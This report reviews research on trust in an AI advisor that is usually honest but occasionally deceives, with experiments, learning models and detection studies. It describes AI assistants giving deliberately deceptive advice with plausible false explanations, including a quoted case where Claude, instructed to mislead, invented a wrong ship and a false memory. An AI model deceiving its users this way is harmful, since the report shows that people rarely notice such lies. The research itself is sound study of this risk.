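# Trust in an AI Advisor That Occasionally Deceives, over Repeated Decisions

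## The situation: an advisor that is usually honest and sometimes deceives

People now take advice from AI systems on purchases, health, money and work, and many go back to the same system day after day. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study how much people come to trust and follow such a system over repeated decisions, and whether they get better at telling its good advice from its bad. Most of this work concerns systems that make honest mistakes. This report covers the narrower case of an advisor that is usually right but occasionally misleads on purpose, and gives plausible reasons in both cases.

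*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an AI system can come to mislead its user. Some shopping and customer-service assistants steer people toward particular products, and flaws in training can leave a system with aims its user does not share.

### Three hundred questions to one assistant

Suppose a woman asks one assistant 300 questions in a year, such as which vacuum cleaner to buy, which insurance plan costs less, and whether a supplement is worth taking. The assistant gives good advice on 270 of them. On 21 it gives wrong advice because its information is old or muddled. These are errors, since it does not intend to mislead her. On the other nine it gives deceptive advice, recommending the worse option because the company behind it has instructed it to favour a partner's product. When it also tells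 her, falsely, that the cheaper supplement never reaches the bloodstream, it gives a deceptive explanation, meaning reasons that make the deceptive advice look sound.

The assistant's track record, the share of its advice that has been right so far, is 90 per cent. Its deception rate, the share of its recommendations that are deceptive, is 3 per cent. The woman knows neither figure. What she can know depends on feedback, which means seeing the correct answer or the outcome after a decision. A pharmacist may tell her that the two supplements are identical, or the vacuum cleaner may fail within a month, but she will never learn what the other insurance plan would have paid. If she finds out that three of the nine deceptive recommendations were wrong, the detection rate is one third. Detection here means only that she knows the advice was bad, and she may well put it down to a mistake.

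Trust is a person's belief that the assistant is able and willing to give good advice. Reliance is whether, or how far, she follows the assistant's advice. Discernment is following good advice more often than bad, and neither trust nor reliance shows whether she does this.

Discernment needs a separate term from reliance because either can change without the other. Suppose she follows nine in ten recommendations regardless of quality, so she follows 243 of the 270 good ones and 27 of the 30 bad ones. Her reliance is high, but her discernment is zero. Suppose her three discoveries then make her trust the assistant less, and the next year she follows six in ten regardless of quality, 162 good and 18 bad. She follows nine fewer bad recommendations but also 81 fewer good ones, and her discernment is still zero. If she had kept following nine in ten of the good recommendations and only three in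 ten of the bad, her overall reliance would have fallen only slightly, from 270 recommendations to 252, and she would have been far better off.

The research literature mostly calls this skill "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. In her first year the woman accepts 27 bad recommendations and rejects 27 good ones, so the two errors are equally common. In her second year she accepts 18 bad ones and rejects 108 good ones, so under-reliance is much more common.

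### The repeated advice experiment

Researchers cannot watch 300 private decisions and know which recommendations were lies, so they run small experiments in which they control the advisor. These experiments are modeled on the judge-advisor system, a standard design in the psychology of advice in which a person (the "judge") answers a question alone, receives advice, and answers again. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets of this kind, in which the judge usually estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities.

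Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. When people see the advice before answering and then agree with it, they may have followed it or may have already thought the same. Recording the first answer lets researchers see whether people replace a wrong answer with the advisor's right one, or keep a right answer despite bad advice.

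Jones and colleagues extended the design to a series of conversations with a deceptive advisor. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, one at a time for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to state falsehoods. In the main version of the design, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation and others never did, so the researchers could isolate the effect of feedback.

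Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of an AI's explanations in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. Participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons for it. For a false headline about a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive explanation cited a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh, the kind of detail that makes a claim seem checked. The study's main result is that deceptive explanations can persuade more than honest ones. This result depends on the answer key, which is wrong for one of the paper's sample items. The key marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true, so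 it counts the correct reply, that flight recorders are orange, as deceptive.

Some studies use longer series of decisions, but their advisors do not lie. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. For some participants, these included a short run of wrong answers with high confidence scores. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, 54 times with each of seven artificial advisors. The researchers described the advisors without any hint of intention.

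| Study | Decisions with one advisor | Wrong advice | Reasons | Correct answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 5 | none, half or all of the first four, on instruction | yes, in conversation | to some participants |
| Danry and colleagues | 20 | half, on instruction | to some participants | no |
| Zonca and colleagues | 54 | varies with the adviser's skill | no, a confidence rating only | yes |
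| Dhuliawala and colleagues | 60 | about 30 per cent, plus the run of confident errors | no, a confidence score only | yes |

None of these designs uses a deception rate near 3 per cent, because many participants would never be deceived. If each recommendation has a 3 per cent chance of being deceptive, 54 per cent of people who make 20 decisions will encounter no deception, as will 86 per cent of those who make five. Researchers raise the rate so that they have something to measure, but users then have far more chances to notice deception when the advisor lies half the time than they would at 3 per cent.

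### Why trust ratings and following come apart

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, for example on a scale from one to seven. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their outputs, distinguishes this attitude from reliance, a behaviour researchers can observe directly, and cautions against using a measure of one to draw conclusions about the other.

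A person can follow an advisor she distrusts because the alternatives are worse. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students who doubted AI answers but relied on them heavily, because the assistant was private and always available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight students cannot show how common this is, and the evidence of reliance came more from their accounts than from observation, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. Such reliance can even make sense. Someone who would get a two-option question right half the time on her own does better to follow an advisor that is right 70 per cent of the time, even if she distrusts it.

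People can also trust an advisor without relying on it. The same students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. A person may also rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with her, as Raees and Papangelis note, and then her rating is a poor guide to what she will do when it disagrees.

A trust rating also sums up a person's whole experience with an advisor, while reliance happens one decision at a time. In *PaperTrail (2026)*, an interface that showed a language model's claims beside the evidence for them lowered people's trust ratings without a detectable change in their reliance, though with 26 participants a small change could easily have gone undetected. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had watched an advisor fail every time rated it unreliable but still often followed it, so their ratings alone would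 have wrongly suggested that they were safe.

### What researchers measure

The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the person ends up choosing the answer the advisor argued for. It needs a baseline, because people who are unsure change their answers even without persuasion. Jones and colleagues put the chance of such a switch at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. At 20 per cent confidence that chance is 40 per cent, so a persuasion rate of 45 per cent is barely above the baseline. At 95 per cent confidence the chance is only 2.5 per cent, and the same persuasion rate is far above it.

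Confidence change measures how far a person moves towards or away from the advisor's answer, even if she doesn't switch answers. The scale runs from −100, certain of the opposite answer, to +100, certain of the advisor's. Someone who moves from 60 per cent confidence in her own answer to 20 per cent confidence in the advisor's goes from −60 to +20. Jones and colleagues halve this 80-point difference, so that the largest possible change is 100 points, and record a shift of 40.

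Where the question asks for a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the woman thinks a used bicycle is worth $200, the assistant says $300, and she settles on $230, the weight is 0.3, which is about the typical value that Bailey and colleagues report. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it fully. The weight can be misleadingly large when the advice is close to her first guess. If the assistant had said $202 and she had settled on $210, the weight would be 5. Averages can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that a mean of 0.3 need not come from people who move 30% of the way each time. It could come from a person who ignores seven recommendations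 and fully adopts three, and which three she adopts matters a great deal when some of the advice is deceptive.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models how this weight depends on trust. If a person treats her own guess and the advice as two noisy readings of the truth, the best weight on the advice is *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the precision she credits to the advice divided by the precision of her own guess. Equal precision gives a weight of one half, and a weight of 0.3 means she credits the advice with about 43 per cent of the precision of her own guess. Deception breaks the assumption that the advice is just a noisy reading of the truth. In the model, the advisor may choose its number to pull her toward a target of its own, while she still treats that number as an honest but noisy estimate. A single weight can then describe how far she moves toward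 the advice in general, but not which recommendations she should move toward and which she should ignore.

Participants in the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues judged whether the system's answer was correct, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment, and then saw whether they had won. The researchers preferred bets to self-reports because what people report often differs from what they do. They treat the size of the bet as a measure of trust, but a person who is sure the system is wrong can also bet the full 10 cents, so a large bet may reflect confidence in one's own judgment of the system. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants played a trust game. The researchers warned them that an AI would try to maximise its own total, and participants then chose how many of 100 points to send it. The points tripled on the way, and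 the AI decided how many to return. This game comes closer to measuring trust in the AI's intentions, but participants played it only once.

### Why one encounter cannot show learning

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' account, a person comes to each decision with a mental model of the system, a set of expectations about when it will be right. She uses the model to accept or reject the advice, sees what happens, and learns by revising the model before the next decision. A study with a single encounter measures only the expectations people brought with them, and two people who respond identically at first may respond differently by the tenth lie.

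Most experiments on AI persuasion study a single encounter. Jones and colleagues point out that these experiments could understate how persuasive an assistant becomes if familiarity builds trust, or overstate it if people are good at spotting unreliable advisors. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers also mostly measure reliance in one-off interactions and seldom track how it changes.

Repeated decisions show how trust changes only if the early and late questions are comparable. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the last question was the one each participant felt least sure about, so a rise in persuasion at the end could be due to the question rather than the advisor's record. Their fourth experiment drew early and late questions from the same pool. It also helps to compare people who see outcomes with people who do not. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome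 Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) did this by tracking the weight of advice from task to task in both groups.

Jones and colleagues observe that, outside the laboratory, feedback on advice may come late, as with financial or dietary advice, or may reflect other causes besides the advice, as when a job application fails. On historical or interpersonal questions, it may never come.

### Three views of what experience does

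One view is that experience protects people, because they can notice the effects of bad advice and gradually adjust how much they rely on the advisor to match how reliable it is. A second view is that people keep relying heavily on an advisor that rarely deceives them, because its good recommendations sustain their confidence and they don't notice most of the bad ones. The third view is that experience makes people more distrustful but no better at telling good advice from bad, so those who catch the advisor deceiving them follow even its good advice less.

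The views part on four points:

- whether people learn the right answer after each decision, without which there is little experience to draw on;
- whether a persuasive explanation outweighs the advisor's record, even for someone who knows that record;
- how rare the deception is and how well placed, since a lie on the one decision that matters can cost more than nine on trifles;
- whether people treat a lie differently from a mistake, which determines how hard they punish the advisor when they find one.

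## The view that experience protects people

People have always taken advice from others who sometimes lie to them, and they have kept listening. Those who think experience protects people conclude that listeners must be fairly good at working out whom to believe. They expect the same skill to work on an AI system that a person consults repeatedly, since each consultation gives her another chance to notice that it has given her bad advice.

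### Why listeners stay alert

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set out the theory behind this expectation in *Epistemic Vigilance*. The title is their term for the mental abilities that guard people against false information from others. Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want listeners to do or believe something and have reason to choose whatever message will achieve that, true or false. These interests often overlap but rarely match exactly, so some speakers will gain by lying. If lies harmed listeners more than honest messages helped them, listeners would do better to ignore everyone, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

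People can benefit on average from an advisor's recommendations without detecting its lies, if the lies are rare. The woman who gets 270 good recommendations and nine deceptive ones in a year may be better off for listening even if she never notices a lie. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect some defence against speakers who lie often, but much less reason to expect people to catch an advisor that lies 3 per cent of the time.

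Sperber and colleagues explain why lies should matter more to listeners than mistakes. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so trusting their competence blindly would do little harm. Trusting their honesty blindly would be riskier, because they sometimes gain from misleading us.

Some psychologists doubt that people are vigilant by default. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. When participants were distracted during the signal, they later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people first accept what they hear and examine it afterwards, if at all. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. Later experimenters used statements whose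 falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues add that if people examined information only when circumstances called for it, they would already need some vigilance to recognise those circumstances.

They compare listening to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust the people around them but still watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Similarly, a listener can trust an advisor and still be ready to notice a bad answer. On this account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and it takes little effort until something looks wrong.

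The ability to guard against deception appears early in life. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker's claims to a mean one's. Children did not understand until about age four that a speaker described as a liar was saying something false, and their ability to recognise a lie kept improving through the fifth and sixth years. But the children were given a description of the speaker, which users of an AI system seldom have.

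Vigilance may also prevent some lies. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013), a reply to criticism from Kourken Michaelian, argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers check them. A person who expects to be caught has less to gain from lying. This deterrent works for an AI assistant only if the company behind it loses something when a user catches the assistant lying. One customer who notices a bad recommendation and says nothing will not make the company change the assistant's instructions.

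### How an advisor's reputation changes

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They also formed opinions of advisors quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

Both habits look like protection against deception. People in these experiments would usually earn more if they took more advice, so psychologists have tended to treat discounting advice as a flaw. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring to the laboratory habits from a world in which trusting too much can do great harm. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* similarly argues that a person's own mind works for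 her benefit while other people may want to mislead her, so some bias toward her own beliefs makes sense. But someone who gives every recommendation 30 per cent weight loses less to each lie and also gains less from each honest answer, and she has not learned to tell them apart.

### Learning from prediction errors

To protect herself more selectively, a person has to learn how far she can rely on a particular advisor. Psychologists often model this as learning from prediction errors, the differences between what a person expected and what happened. The simplest version has one line:

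new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The expectation is the probability she assigns to the advisor being right, from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, also between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes her expectation.

Suppose her expectation starts at 0.5 and her learning rate is 0.2. The first recommendation is good, so the prediction error is 0.5 and her expectation rises by a fifth of that, to 0.6. Three more good recommendations raise it to 0.68, 0.74 and 0.80. The next one is bad, so the prediction error is about −0.8 and her expectation drops to 0.64. She needs three more good recommendations to get above 0.8.

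This reproduces the uneven pattern that Yaniv and Kleinberger found, without assuming that people take bad news more seriously than good. A good reputation is easy to damage because a failure surprises her more than another success does. When she expects success with probability 0.9, one failure shifts her expectation nine times as far as one success. People may also learn faster from failures than from successes, which would make the drop steeper.

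With a learning rate of 0.2, the effect of any one experience on the user's trust roughly halves every three decisions, so she soon forgives a single lapse. A higher rate would help her catch an advisor whose behaviour had changed, but would also make her overreact to honest mistakes. Engineers can use the same rule to estimate a user's trust as she works. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares this estimate with simpler ones, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five decisions, by checking each against the trust that users reported.

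Two experiments tested whether people keep up when a human advisor's intentions change. In 2008, Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options while another player, who had reasons to help at some times and to mislead at others, suggested which to pick. Participants' choices fitted a model that simultaneously learned how often each option paid off and how often the suggestions were right. In 2014, Andreea Diaconescu and colleagues gave human advisors a financial incentive to help players in some phases and mislead them in others. The model that best explained the players' choices tracked both the advisor's current intentions and how changeable those intentions were.

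Among studies of human advisors, these experiments give the view its best support, because the advisors sometimes meant to mislead and people adjusted. Participants also had everything they needed to learn from prediction errors, because they saw the correct option after every choice and the advisors misled them often enough to leave a clear pattern.

### Ten questions with a persuasive language model

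The most direct support for this view involving AI comes from an experiment in which the AI tried to mislead people. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions, with bonuses for the most accurate. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with another person, and 354 did so with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader, human or AI, to argue for the right or wrong answer. They told quiz takers only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The human persuaders could also earn bonuses.

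Liu and colleagues report "compliance", which is the persuasion rate.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion rate, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuasion rate, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change per question, right answer | −0.45 points | +0.24 points |
| Change per question, wrong answer | −1.58 points | −0.03 points |
| Overall persuasion rate before and after a quiz taker saw through a lie | 72.6% → 60.5% | 60.0% → 59.1% |

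People who worked alone chose the wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time, and Claude's persuasion raised that to about 46 per cent. Most quiz takers resisted most of Claude's lies, but largely because they already knew the answers.

This view depends on how persuasion rates changed over the ten questions. Of the four changes, only the fall in Claude's persuasion rate for wrong answers is statistically distinguishable from zero. Its smaller decline for right answers could be chance, as could both changes for human persuaders. If the averages in the table describe the middle of the quiz, Claude's persuasion rate fell from about 53 per cent on the first question to about 39 per cent on the last for wrong answers, and from about 91 to 87 per cent for right ones. By this estimate the gap between the two widened from 38 points to 48, so people became more discerning as well as less compliant.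 A follow-up with another language model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar pattern, with persuasion rates falling by 1.29 points per question for wrong answers and 0.43 for right ones.

Liu and colleagues describe no feedback between questions, and they revealed the correct answers only in a debriefing after the quiz. Quiz takers therefore had to recognise bad advice from what they already knew or from the way the model argued.

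Many of the questions allowed people who already knew the answer to catch the deception. One asked whether the Beagle was the ship on which Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage. Told to argue for the wrong answer, Claude replied that the ship was HMS Endeavour, that people confused the two because Darwin wrote about beagles, and that it remembered studying this in a history of science class. Someone who knows about Darwin's voyage would learn from that reply that the advisor can mislead her, while someone who doesn't would have a plausible reason to answer incorrectly.

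To find people in the first position, Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which the persuader argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80 per cent confident in the right one. After such a case, Claude's overall persuasion rate was 12 points lower, and DeepSeek's fell from 67.0 to 57.4 per cent. The rate for human persuaders barely fell. These drops followed lies that had failed, so they do not show that people lose trust after being fooled.

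One weakness of the comparison is that people who see through a lie probably know more than others, which makes them harder to persuade anyway. But if that fully explained the drop, persuasion should also have dropped after quiz takers saw through a human persuader, and it barely did. Another weakness is that the result combines honest and deceptive persuasion, so some of the drop may come from people rejecting good answers.

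Another possible explanation for the decline is that quiz takers tired of the models' style, which was more repetitive than people's. By an automated count, a typical set of conversations contained about five repetitive habits of phrasing for Claude and three for a human. But this would not easily explain why the decline was concentrated in the wrong answers. Believing that the partner was an AI also does not seem to have been enough to cause the decline. About half of those with a human partner thought the partner was an AI, and their willingness to accept wrong answers did not decline, though these groups were small.

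Half of the persuader's arguments were deceptive on average, and the instructions warned people that its input might not help. Both models date from 2024, and a newer one's deception may be harder to detect. Experience reduced the harm over ten questions, but even under these conditions, Claude still led people to wrong answers on the tenth question more often than they would have reached them alone.

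### Adjusting to an AI that makes honest mistakes

Studies of AI systems that are sometimes wrong but not deceptive also show people adjusting. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023), 245 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 20 judgments with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned after each one whether the decision was correct.

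The researchers explained these decisions with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which a person moves between states that nobody can observe directly. Here the states were low, medium and high trust. Before each decision, her trust may stay the same or change, with probabilities that depend on the task and the last outcome. She then accepts or rejects the advice, with a probability that depends on her trust, the task and the last outcome. The researchers estimated the probabilities that best explained everyone's choices.

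In the fitted model, people with high trust were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay at that level after following correct advice than after following wrong advice. Wrong advice raised the chance of a fall in trust even among people who had rejected it. Correct advice raised the chance of moving to a higher level only slightly, and only among people who had rejected it. Yaniv and Kleinberger found a similar unevenness in how people revise the reputations of human advisors. Li and colleagues named the trust states according to how often people in each state followed the advice, so the model is better evidence of reliance than of what people felt or believed.

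Li and colleagues also tested an older model in which trust moves part of the way toward each new experience, much as in the prediction-error rule. It sometimes predicted the share of the group that would follow the advice about as well as the newer model did, but it was significantly worse at predicting what individuals would do. The simple rule may therefore describe groups better than individuals.

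Experiments on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, also suggest that experience protects people. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports that AI advice helped people spot deepfakes, and that it made no difference whether the advice came during the decision or after a first judgment. People's willingness to agree with the AI varied with their trust, which they updated based on how capable they expected it to be. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) found that 400 participants adjusted how much they depended on a deepfake detector based on the risk they perceived and the predictions it gave them. These advisors were imperfect but not deceptive, so the experiments cannot show whether people would adjust as well to one that chose when to deceive.

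Some people make the same kind of adjustment for themselves outside the laboratory. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by language models. About half said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss and 31 per cent a large one. Some varied their trust with the stakes, including one who trusted the answers completely when a mistake would do no harm but said that for important matters "it's more like 70-80%".

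Checking only some answers seems a sensible way to ration attention, and it fits the idea that people are more vigilant when something matters. But a deceptive advisor could exploit it. Half of the respondents checked answers selectively, some only when an answer looked wrong or strange, and a deceptive explanation is meant to stop an answer from looking wrong. One respondent usually trusted the model for purchasing decisions and would be an easy target for an assistant that favoured a partner's products.

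The survey recorded what people said at one time, and Ryser and colleagues note that some contradicted themselves, claiming to check everything while accepting the model's summaries without question. Some lost trust only because the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that the example made every earlier answer feel unsafe. Any mistakes in those answers had not caused the same doubt.

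### Where the warning comes from

In all of these cases people adjusted because they had some sign that the advice was bad, or might be. Behrens, Diaconescu and Li and their colleagues gave participants the right answer after every decision. The quiz takers used their own knowledge, and the survey respondents mostly noticed poor content. Li and colleagues caution that their model may not hold where people get no immediate feedback on the AI's performance, and Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that users who know little about a subject can keep trusting an AI when they shouldn't, because they don't notice its hallucinations.

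A person who learns exactly as the prediction-error rule describes can come to trust an assistant more after it lies to her. Suppose the woman gives her assistant a 0.8 chance of being right, with the same learning rate as before, and buys the more expensive supplement on its dishonest advice. If her pharmacist tells her that the cheaper one is identical, the outcome counts as 0 and her expectation falls to 0.64. If nobody tells her and she feels well, she may count the outcome as 1, and her expectation rises to 0.84.

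Defenders of the view can answer that most people have some source of correction, such as a pharmacist, a vacuum cleaner that breaks, or their own knowledge. Jones and colleagues tested how much correction people need by giving some participants the right answers and withholding them from others. But people most need advice on subjects they can't judge for themselves, where their own knowledge is least likely to help them spot bad advice.

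## The view that rare, undetected deception keeps reliance high

An undetected lie can raise a person's trust, as it could for the woman who felt well after buying the more expensive supplement. An advisor that deceives rarely, and mostly on matters its user can't judge, could therefore earn a better reputation than it deserves, and the user would keep following all its advice, including the lies.

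### A learning model in which lies count as successes

A small model makes the claim exact. Suppose a user is unsure what share of an assistant's recommendations are good. A Beta distribution, a standard tool for describing uncertainty about a proportion, can represent her opinion with two numbers that work like counts. Beta(8, 2) describes someone whose opinion is as favourable, and as firm, as if she had already seen eight good recommendations and two bad ones. This is her prior, the opinion she holds before she has any experience with this assistant. After each recommendation she adds one to the first number if the advice seemed good, or one to the second if it seemed bad:

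estimated reliability = (8 + apparent successes) / (10 + apparent successes + apparent failures)

She starts at 8/10, or 80 per cent. Over the following months she gets 100 recommendations, of which 95 are good and five are lies. (The example leaves out honest errors.) She discovers one lie and takes the other four for good advice, so she counts 99 successes and one failure. This brings her to 107/110, or about 97 per cent, compared with the assistant's true record of 95 per cent.

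| What she discovers | Apparent successes | Apparent failures | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lies | 100 | 0 | 108/110 = 98.2% |
| One lie | 99 | 1 | 107/110 = 97.3% |
| One lie, which she counts five times | 99 | 5 | 107/114 = 93.9% |
| All five lies | 95 | 5 | 103/110 = 93.6% |

Even if she discovers all five lies, her estimate ends slightly below 95 per cent, and it falls short of 95 only because she started with a cautious opinion.

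Suppose that on her own she would answer 60 per cent of these questions correctly, and that she can't tell which recommendations are lies. She then does best to follow the assistant whenever she thinks it is right more than 60 per cent of the time. In every row of the table she follows all 100 recommendations, including the lies. Her estimate of the assistant's accuracy would fall to 60 per cent only if she counted the one lie she discovered as 69 failures.

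Other learning rules give much the same result. The prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.2 gives far more weight to recent experience, yet one discovered lie would lower her expectation only from 0.97 to 0.78, and a second immediately after would lower it to 0.62. She would have to discover three lies in a row before she expected to do better on her own, and she discovers a lie in only one of every 100 recommendations.

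As recommendations accumulate, her starting opinion matters less, and her estimate approaches one minus the product of the deception rate and the detection rate, here 1 − (0.05 × 0.2), or 99 per cent. If she counted each discovered lie five times, her estimate would settle at about 95 per cent, because she misses four lies for every one she finds. The fragility of reputations that Yaniv and Kleinberger found could then roughly correct for unnoticed failures.

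The model's weakest assumption is that users count advice as correct unless they discover it was wrong. A more careful user would count only the advice she had checked. If she checked 20 of the 100 recommendations at random and found one lie, her estimate would be 27/30, or 90 per cent, and with more checks it would approach the true 95 per cent. But few people keep such records, and on many questions they never learn the correct answer. The careful user would still follow every recommendation, since 90 per cent is far above 60.

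The view combines two claims, and the one about reliance is better supported. Someone who cannot tell the lies from the rest gets 95 of 100 answers right by following everything and 60 by following nothing, whether or not her estimate of the advisor's reliability is accurate. An inflated estimate does harm by making checks seem pointless. If her estimate is 99 per cent, she expects to find one bad recommendation in 100 checks, when she would find five. If she checks less as a result, she finds fewer lies, and her estimate rises further. The count of right answers also ignores how much harm each lie does, which matters if the advisor reserves its lies for the decisions with the most at stake.

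### Why people rarely suspect a lie

The model depends on a low detection rate, and research on lying between people gives reasons to expect one. The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that people presume others are honest unless something prompts them to doubt it. Without such a prompt, they believe statements without considering whether they might be lies. Levine considers this presumption useful, because most communication is honest and people could not communicate efficiently if they questioned all of it. The presumption also leaves them open to occasional deceit.

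On this theory, people become suspicious only when something prompts them to be. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives the example of psychology experiments, in which a research assistant often poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor. If researchers asked them whether the other person was lying, some would start to wonder, but the question would be the prompt. Levine argues that people detect almost none of the lies they hear when nobody raises the possibility of deception.

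Levine thinks doubt takes effort and needs a trigger, whereas Sperber and colleagues think people constantly monitor what they hear with little effort. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues fits either account, because its instructions gave people a reason to doubt from the start. A woman who asks her usual assistant about a supplement gets no such warning, and a deceptive explanation makes her less likely to become suspicious on her own.

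People detect lies poorly even when prompted to look for them. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. They correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, even though they knew that some statements were false.

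When lies are rare, a user who judges this poorly does worse than one who believes everything. Suppose the user judged each of her 100 recommendations with the accuracy Bond and DePaulo found. She would suspect two or three of the five lies, but also 37 of the 95 honest recommendations. If she then answered the suspect questions herself, with 60 per cent accuracy, she would get about 82 of the 100 right. Believing everything would have given her 95 right answers, though she would have caught none of the lies. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* notes more generally that where nearly everyone is honest, people who presume honesty will be right nearly every time.

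A more sceptical temperament would not help much either. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, large replication studies have found that trusting people believe more of what they hear, true or false, but are no better or worse at telling the two apart. Levine reports that suspicion similarly makes people more accurate about lies but less accurate about truths, and that these effects cancel out across the usual laboratory mix of lies and truths.

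Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, a reply to Levine, do not accept that belief is a default. They favour Chris Street's theory that people look for reliable cues and, when they find none, make an "educated guess" based on the fact that most communication is honest. This is closer to the Beta model, in which the user has an estimate and acts on it. Street's and Levine's theories predict the same behaviour when an advisor lies 5 per cent of the time. If the advisor began to lie often, Street's theory predicts that the user would believe it less and less as her experience changed, while Levine's predicts that she would keep believing it until something made her think of deception.

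This research applies only partly to an AI advisor. Levine's theory concerns people talking to people, and much of the research behind the 54 per cent figure had judges assess a speaker from the way he looked and sounded. Text from an AI system has no face or voice. Levine thinks these cues are nearly worthless anyway, because some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere. He writes that people do much better outside the laboratory, because they can weigh a speaker's motives, compare the statement with what they know and look up the facts. A user can do all of this with an assistant's claims, often in a minute or two. She still needs a reason to start, and most everyday lies between people never come to light, according to research cited in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020).

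### Complacency about a steady machine

People who rely on machines can overlook failures that nobody has disguised. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had operators supervise an automated system that sometimes failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some operators and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the operators with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the failures, an effect the researchers called automation-induced "complacency". The effect depended on how busy the operators were. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability varied or not.

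Someone who asks an assistant which insurance plan to buy is usually doing other things too, and often asks in order to give the choice less attention. If complacency carries over to advice, a consistently good assistant would make her less alert than one that is visibly worse in some weeks. But the experiment compared constant with varying reliability, not rare with frequent failures, so it cannot show that rarity alone makes people less alert. It may also understate the problem, because an operator who looked in the right place could see that the automation had failed, while a user who rereads a deceptive explanation may find it just as convincing.

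### Advisors that mislead people and still seem helpful

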